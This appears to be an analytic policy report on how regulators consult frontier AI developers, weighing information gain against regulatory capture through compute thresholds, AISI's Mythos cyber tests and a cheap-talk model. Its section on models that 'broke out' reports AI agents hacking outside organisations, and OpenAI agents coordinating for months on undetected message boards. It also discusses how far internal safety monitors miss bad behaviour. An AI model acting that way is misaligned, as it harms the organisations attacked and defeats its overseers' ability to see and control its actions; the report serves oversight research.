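# Regulatory Consultation with Frontier AI Developers: Information Gain and the Risk of Capture

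## What does it mean to consult frontier AI developers, and why is capture the worry?

In a regulatory consultation, a public body asks outsiders for facts and views before it makes a rule or while it applies one. Some consultations are open to all, some go only to chosen groups, and some are early, exploratory discussions with those likely to have the information. For frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest current level of capability, most of the people with the information work for the few companies that train the models. Those companies see what a model can do before its release and how it fails, but any rule on frontier models would also bind them.

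*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, argues that the expertise regulators need lies almost entirely with the firms they would regulate. Public bodies have smaller budgets, struggle to match private salaries, and run into intellectual-property rights when they ask for details. Regulators who avoid the companies may write rules for systems they do not understand, but relying on them may lead regulators to write the rules the companies want. Von Knebel considers this tension unavoidable and asks only how to structure the consultation.

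### Who the frontier developers are

At the end of 2026, there are few enough frontier AI developers to name individually. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, covers five of the leading ones: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

There are so few frontier developers largely because of cost. Training and running these models takes a great deal of computing capacity ("compute"), which Epoch AI measures in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By its median estimates, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, used about 600,000. A company with a million could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026)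 cites reported 2025 cloud computing bills of $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic, whose total revenue that year was $4.5 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. A newcomer needs backers willing to cover losses on that scale.

The boundary of the group is unclear, though. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from large cloud companies. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. These suppliers have their own stake in the rules. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are also close behind. Their models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Outside researchers can therefore examine models close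 to the frontier of a few months earlier, but they still cannot see what a developer saw before release or what it runs only in-house.

Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that because few firms build frontier systems, a government can get a relatively clear view of them without a massive increase in its own capacity.

### How regulators hear from them

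Consultation channels differ mainly in who can take part and who can see what they say. The most public is the open call for comment. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Most agencies post the comments online. The EU's Better Regulation framework also requires public consultations.

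*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) finds little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry take control of what regulators know. The study collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related US dockets (the official files of a proposed rule or a request for information). It set aside 10,452 as too short to hold much substance, about 80% of them from individuals, and kept 2,664 after further exclusions. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. Because the study counts citations and references, it misses unpublished knowledge, which is often the most valuable knowledge a developer has. Companies can also reach regulators in other ways, which this finding does not cover.

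One form of consultation is the invitation-only workshop or expert group. A regulator can put detailed questions to people able to answer them, but its choice of participants shapes the answers. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members, of whom four were ethicists, and von Knebel cites one participant's complaint of "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped red lines against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines, in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

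In a bilateral meeting, with no competitor in the room, a company can discuss trade secrets and unreleased models, and the public usually learns little of what it said. Much of this contact takes place before any formal consultation opens. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, 13 named advocacy, and nine named information management.

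Standing forums give regulators and developers regular contact. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Membership* page. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) explains that applicants must show they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. This condition excludes small firms by design. In February 2024 the Forum became a founding member of the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute, then the American government's testing body. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

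Finally, a company can let officials test the model itself, so they can observe its behaviour instead of relying on a description. Ball lists government testing for national security risks before deployment among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory powers, does this kind of work. As long as access is voluntary, however, the company decides which version officials see and when.

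### Asking, requiring and looking

All these channels address an information asymmetry, where one party knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe. For example, a landlord showing a flat in July may know that the bedroom wall goes mouldy every January, but the prospective tenant does not. The tenant can ask about damp, the law can require the landlord to declare it, or the tenant can bring a surveyor.

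In a consultation, officials ask a company questions, and the company may decline to answer or answer only the parts it likes. Compulsory reporting removes that choice, at least on paper. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models, require large developers to submit quarterly confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York also requires them to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. California does not require this statement and assumes that officials will identify the companies on their own. In an inspection, officials or experts they appoint examine the models and records directly.

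Even with the stronger tools, regulators still need to ask developers for information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which compares these laws, describes a circular problem. To establish that a law covers a company's internal system, a regulator needs facts about the system's training compute, capabilities and use, but it has no authority to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. The regulator may not even know that the system exists.

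In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) distinguishes two things that officials lack, technical skill and knowledge of practice. They can partly buy technical skill by hiring better engineers. Knowledge of practice includes how users behave, how a company tunes its systems once they are in use, and how it weighs one risk against another. It is local and often unwritten, so officials who recognise the gap go to the people who have it. Dickinson argues that those people have every reason to describe the problem in a way that favours rules they can already meet.

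### What capture means

The classic statement of the worry is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms want to use the state's power to coerce, which they lack themselves. They may seek subsidies, fixed prices or curbs on substitute products, but often they prefer control over who may enter the market, since new entrants would take a share of any subsidy. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.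 Firms succeed because each has a great deal at stake, while the cost to any one voter is too small to be worth a fight.

Stigler overstated the case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that business often fights costly rules and loses, and that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of the article, which is hard to explain if regulation exists to shelter incumbents. His statistics on truck weights could also reflect safety concerns, because thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Carrigan and Coglianese also note that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article.

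In Stigler's account, firms trade mostly in votes and money. The regulator's own ignorance plays little part, though it is the central issue for frontier AI. Later economists included it. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the field, uses a model in the tradition of Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in which a legislature relies on a regulator to find out what a firm knows about itself, and the firm may reward the regulator for keeping quiet. The review also covers lobbying through the supply of information, and the "revolving door" of staff between agencies and industry. Its definition of capture, as Dickinson quotes it, has a broad sense, in which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms", and a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies end up "manipulating the state agencies that are supposed to control them".

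The broad sense of capture is not much use here because it includes ordinary influence. If a developer shows officials that a test they plan to require cannot detect the danger it is meant for, and they change the test, the company has influenced the rule and improved it. Capture also differs from corruption, in which an official takes a private benefit in return for a decision. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that writers routinely confuse capture with both influence and corruption. In their definition, regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This can happen without anyone breaking a law, and an official may sincerely come to share the industry's view. The bar for proof is high, because a rule that happens to suit the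 industry is not enough to show capture.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the older such a body gets, the more it inclines to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss, who set a strict standard for proving capture, observe that the letter records only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

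Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when the regulation is still better than none, and strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. The distinction affects the remedy. Dickinson cites the danger of capture as one reason to leave AI largely to the courts and general law. Von Knebel starts from much the same diagnosis but asks governments to build their own expertise. Carpenter and Moss would be wary of Dickinson's approach, since they think writers on capture are too quick to abandon regulation when they find some of it.

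Consultation is most vulnerable to what von Knebel and others call information capture. Companies can overwhelm a regulator with complex material, or share only a chosen part of what they know, until its decisions rest on industry's data alone. This can happen even if every statement they submit is true. A single submission can also combine knowledge with a commercial request. Dickinson cites OpenAI's March 2025 letter to the White House science office, written while the government was preparing a national AI plan, which recommended a ban on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such a ban might serve national security, but it would also remove a competitor, and officials had to judge how much weight to give each of these effects.

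### Where impact analysis comes in

Many governments try to make such judgements more systematic with an impact analysis, also called an impact assessment. Before the government decides, officials write a document that sets out the problem, the policy options (usually including doing nothing), and the likely effects of each, including who would gain or lose. As part of this work, they do stakeholder mapping, which means listing the groups that a policy concerns and sorting them by traits such as interest, influence and expertise. For most policies, these traits are spread across different groups. A frontier developer is likely to rank high on all of them, so it is an obvious party to consult even though relying on it is awkward.

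Two claims about consulting frontier AI developers need testing. The first is that it yields information available nowhere else, which would be false if independent testers, academics, former employees or compulsory reports could supply the same facts. The second is that it gives the consulted firms undue influence, which would be false if the rules would have been much the same without them, or changed only because the firms were right. Both claims can be true, because a regulator that can get a fact from only one company will find it hard to dispute that company's interpretation of it.

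## What do regulators learn from frontier developers that they could not learn otherwise?

Information gain is the reduction in a regulator's uncertainty, and it depends on what the regulator already knew and who else could have supplied the fact. Officials learn almost nothing when a company tells them its new model writes good code, since anyone can subscribe and try it. They learn more when it tells them how much compute went into training the model, which outsiders can only estimate. Six kinds of private knowledge matter most for rules on frontier AI: what unreleased models can do, how companies use their models in-house, what has gone wrong, how well safeguards work, how much compute went into training, and what a rule would cost to follow. Outsiders can check some of these far better than others.

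### What the companies know and who can check it

The obvious example is information about unreleased models, since anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but until then outsiders need the company's permission. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts of the company's training results since 2023. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), picked out three points at the end of the charts for models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

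Some models may never be released publicly. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest models, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The story also shows that officials can learn about these models from employees as well as company spokespeople. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a stream of similar warnings from people in the industry. Such warnings give officials a reason to investigate, but they don't provide measurements of the models.

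Internal use leaves even fewer traces outside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) summarises figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and took part in more than 90% of it. More than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at the same time on the internal platform. In one week of July, 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for research and development went to safety work. Nobody outside the company could have derived these figures, because estimates of a company's chips give a rough idea of how much computing it has but not of how it uses that computing.

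Developers can give outsiders access to evidence that is not public. Anthropic invited METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own progress, and gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate ranges from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, but the result surprised specialists. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Based on public models alone, one could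 still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, but the internal models' scores ruled that out. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, so METR's review raised the public estimate to about two and added an assessment from outside the company.

Readers still have to take much on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. For its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed an Anthropic risk report, METR had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and it tried to mark every conclusion that rested on non-public evidence. But METR gets access by invitation, and one of its staff told a California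 Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

A company can report accurate numbers about its safeguards without showing how much they miss, which is the main question. Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion decisions by its internal agents and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 20,000. That count includes only what the monitors caught. To learn how much they miss, someone has to plant bad behaviour and see whether the monitors detect it, or attack the safeguards and see whether they hold.

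Government testers can find weaknesses in a frontier system that its developer does not know about. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took over from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's September 2025 account, CAISI found two security flaws that the company's engineers had at first thought were useless to an attacker. CAISI's staff combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. CAISI could not have learned of this attack by asking OpenAI, because the company did not know it was possible. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of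 weaknesses. It had access that an ordinary customer would not get, such as unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed.

Regulators can learn from developers what compliance costs, since that information is in the companies' accounts and plans. For a frontier developer the largest cost is probably delay. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June the company had likely given up a large part of a lead of several months. In its share prospectus, filed that month, Anthropic said it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches, 2026), a sceptical commentary that reports both statements,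 points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. It still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Officials can use such documents to check what a company tells them in a consultation, since investors can sue over false statements. They can also ask several companies the same question and compare the answers. If a rule does not exist yet, though, the companies are also guessing what it would cost them.

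### A legal threshold and a number outsiders got wrong

Laws on frontier AI have to identify risky models before anyone has measured the risk. The EU and California both do this by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. The Californian definition has no alternative criterion, so a model just below 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model there, however capable it is.

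On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The opening post of the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it measures roughly the quantity that SB 53 counts.

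If a Claude model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, its provider would have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents in the EU. In California the same model would not count as a frontier model, so the duties to publish a report on its release and to notify the state of critical incidents involving it would not apply. Anthropic itself would probably still be covered, because SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained at least one frontier model, and the word "most" in the statement allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute and replied in the same thread, considers the statement compatible with Mythos and Fable having used more.

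Outsiders overestimated the computation used in training because they had to multiply the number of chips, the training time and the chips' efficiency, and only the company knows all three. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. If 25,000 of them run for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, they perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under California's threshold. At 50%, they perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over it. Epoch AI's estimated totals for each developer do not show how much computation went into one training run.

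Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, on hardware equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the hardware estimate and now suspects that Anthropic trained in a 16-bit number format rather than an 8-bit one. The same chip performs roughly twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the choice of format alone can move a model across a legal threshold measured in operations.

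In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reposted a writer's note (Willison (2025)) about a correction from Anthropic, which said that Sonnet 3.7, then its newest model, was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, which suggested that they would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of the 2026 releases have not. Two months later Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's statement covers one company and does not refute that projection, but it does show that a model can advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

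Training methods keep improving. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 cut the computing needed to train a model of a given strength to about a third. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company with those methods could build its equal with 10²⁶, and next year perhaps with less. California's threshold would stay at 10²⁶ while the models below it got stronger. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects that the lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

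This is a real gain for a legislature. Testing the finished models would not have produced it, because a model's answers do not reveal how many operations went into training it. But the disclosure, which says only "most" and "under", is too coarse to show which models fall on which side of the line. For that, California would need a figure for each model from the company's training records. The company knew its own figures throughout, but the disclosure came fourteen months after the governor signed the law. It was still in time for the first annual review of the law's definitions, which the state's Department of Technology conducts under SB 53 from 2027.

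### Claude Mythos in London and Brussels

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected technology and security companies access so that they could patch their systems first. Outsiders disagreed about how seriously to take the announcement. *That Mythos moment* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that governments concluded that they needed independent verification, and that AISI was well placed to supply it. AISI had early access to the model and had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with its predecessors.

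The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control systems. Because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, the failure is weak evidence of how well it can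 attack industrial equipment.

AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it had told the model to attack and given it network access. The results show that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would get into well-defended ones. With only ten attempts, three successes could plausibly come from a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps is a more reliable measure because it uses every attempt, including the failures.

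AISI published within six days of the announcement. Two days later, according to Farrell (2026) in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk and how to respond. Farrell attributes the speed partly to AISI's freedom to pay technical staff double the normal civil service salary. AISI itself advised organisations to take basic precautions: install security updates, control who has access, and keep logs.

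AISI kept its access after the first report. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May it tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Repeated tests of many models also let AISI estimate a trend. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual growth from just under threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). AISI does not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. No single company could have supplied this estimate, because each has inside access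 only to its own models.

By May, the European Commission had also held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but still had no access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes a press briefing at which the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, spoke of good exchanges with Anthropic but would not tell a journalist whether the Commission had requested access. OpenAI had offered the Commission its cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked. The Commission had not yet decided who would use it, but the candidates included the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

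In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. Months of wrangling over the type and scope of access followed, during which the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable, then eased the restrictions. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. A newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed by then, but ENISA did not get it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds, citing a person familiar with the matter, that AISI did not get it either.

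This is a flawed natural experiment because London and Brussels differed in two ways besides access. AISI already had the staff and the tests, while ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, had no comparable record of testing AI models. Brussels also had legal powers over such models that London lacked, which might make a company more cautious about what it hands over. The Commission could still read AISI's published results, including the 73% and the three in ten, on the same day as everyone else. But it could not run its own tests on systems like those in European hospitals and power grids, or investigate what the model would do under conditions AISI had not tried.

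The comparison shows that the meetings revealed little about what the model could do, the question that mattered in April. AISI answered it in days because it had the model. The Commission talked for weeks without producing a published finding. The talks may have helped bring about Anthropic's later offer to ENISA, but the EU was also lobbying at the time, and OpenAI's offer had made a refusal look worse.

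The September episode is stronger evidence against voluntary access than the May one, because it happened to the institute with the best record. AISI's test of Mythos Preview gave the British government a lead of a few months at most, because new models soon replace old ones and a tester without the latest version knows only about the previous one.

### Models that broke out

In the summer of 2026 the companies disclosed a different kind of event, in which their own models hacked outside organisations. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and by 9 September the count had risen to four incidents. In August OpenAI revealed that its agents had coordinated for months on undetected message boards and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models. CNN reported a similar case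 at Meta that month, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems.

When an AI model breaks into a company's systems, its developer can trace the intrusion to a test and report what it had told the model. Governments could hardly have pieced this together themselves, and the victim sees only an intruder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment. An official who heard only that an AI had hacked a company would choose a different remedy from the one these facts suggest. Part of the fix is to check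 that test environments are sealed, which a rule can require and an inspector can verify.

The companies mostly knew about these cases before any government did, and governments found out when the companies chose to tell them. The one exception on record is a separate case that British government testers, who had access, noticed themselves and reported, and that Anthropic's assessment leaves out. OpenAI's case is a warning about relying on the companies' knowledge at all. If message boards between agents could go undetected for months, an honest answer to an official's question during that time would have been that nothing was wrong.

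California learned of the hack of Hugging Face because OpenAI published it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the hack to meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. McCandlish says that relying on the 10²⁶ training-compute threshold alone also kept the incident out of the rules.

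The disclosures changed what officials did. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that moved up the deadlines for two new laws on AI auditors by about a year and convened a group of experts (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). The group reported in November. Among other things, it proposed that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, report more kinds of incident, and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments as its reason. In the same week the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attacks. None of these proposals is law yet, and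 the legislature does not return until 7 December.

### Facts, old news and opinions

A consultation gives officials facts that change a decision, facts they could have obtained without it, and opinions. In practice, a single submission contains all three, and officials have to separate them.

The incidents are the best example of facts that changed a decision. AISI's results on Mythos are a weaker example, because Anthropic had already said publicly that the model was dangerous, and the British government might have written to businesses for that reason alone. AISI's results showed the limits of the danger, so when the government sent its letter, it had evidence that small and poorly protected companies were most at risk. Anthropic's compute figure has not changed any threshold so far, although it is directly relevant to one.

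Much of what companies tell officials is already public. When Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, headlines treated it as new, but investors had read about such a delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier. The dangers of Mythos were also less exclusive to Anthropic by June than in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a compilation of the public evidence, relays the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A regulator that had waited for a rival's release could have learned much of the same from a more accessible model, but in the meantime nobody else would have warned the people at risk.

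Developers' opinions are easier for regulators to get than other information, but harder to evaluate. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the companies agree on common limits tied to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). A company would stop at each limit until it understood its models well enough to go on. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support the idea. He acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's curve and argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

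Officials who cannot judge between two companies' chief scientists can still use the figures they present. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026) explains that a limit set on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This is because reinforcement learning raises capability without changing the loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the index scores come from differing test set-ups. That weakens comparisons between the companies, but GPT-4.5 and o3 are both OpenAI models. The exchange gave regulators a concrete reason not to limit models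 by loss alone, and it did so because each company had an incentive to correct the other in public.

Regulators learn less from the companies' legislative proposals than from the facts behind them. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to build its successor. Officials may find this sensible, but Anthropic is no better placed than a good economist or security expert to judge how long the period should be. Only the developers have the facts behind the suggestion, such as how quickly a company puts a new model to work on the next one.

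Testing shows what a model can do, and sometimes what its safeguards let through, on the day of the test and under the tester's conditions. It does not show how much compute went into training, how much of the company's research the model does, what the company told its agents before they broke out, or what it plans to train next. To learn these things, officials have to ask the company or make it hand over records. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to make companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and to give government bodies the means to verify it.

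Asking developers questions also improves testing. METR's reviewers needed answers to two dozen questions to understand the evidence Anthropic gave them, and a tester who does not know that a stronger model exists will not ask for it. The officials knew that Mythos 5.1 existed but still did not get access to it.

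## How far can a regulator trust what an interested firm tells it?

When only the developer can answer a question, officials have to judge the answer partly by what the company stands to gain from it. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly with small mathematical models in which one side knows a fact, the other makes a decision, and the two want slightly different decisions. The models are crude, but they show which statements from a biased source deserve more belief.

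### What a company can say without proof

Cheap talk means statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot check, such as a developer's private remark to officials that its next model poses little risk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the listener knows the speaker is biased, there is an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, in which the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the finer the ranges can be. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

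Suppose a regulator has to decide how long a company must wait between finishing a model and releasing it, from 0 to 100 days. The right wait is proportional to the model's risk, a number between 0 and 1 that only the company knows, so a risk of 0.6 calls for 60 days. All risk values are equally likely. The regulator's loss is the square of its error, so a wait that is 20 days off is four times as bad as one that is 10 days off. The company's loss has the same form, but its ideal wait is shorter by an amount *b*. If *b* = 0.05, the company's ideal wait is five days shorter than the right one.

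A five-day difference between what the company wants and what officials want is enough to stop the company from truthfully reporting an exact figure. If officials believed any number they heard, a company whose model needed 60 days would say 55. Officials who expected this would add five days to every answer, so the company would say 50, and this would continue until the figures were uninformative. A coarse report such as "low", "medium" or "high" can still be informative, but only if a company exactly on the boundary between two categories has no preference between them.

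That condition fixes the size of the categories. Officials told a category set the wait at its midpoint. If the category below a boundary has length *l* and the one above has length *u*, their midpoints lie *l*/2 below and *u*/2 above the boundary, and the point halfway between the midpoints is (*u* − *l*)/4 above it. A company on the boundary is indifferent when this halfway point is its ideal wait, which lies *b* below the boundary. So *u* = *l* − 4*b*, and each category is 4*b* shorter than the one below it. With *N* categories, the shortest of length *t*, the lengths add up to *Nt* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1 and *t* must be positive, so the number of distinct messages is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

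For *b* = 0.05 the expression is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the company has three messages to choose from. "Low" covers risks from 0 to 0.533, "medium" from 0.533 to 0.867 and "high" from 0.867 to 1, and the regulator responds with waits of about 27, 70 and 93 days. A company whose model needs 60 days wants 55. The closest wait is 70, so it truthfully says "medium". A company whose model needs 50 days wants 45, so it says "low" and waits 27.

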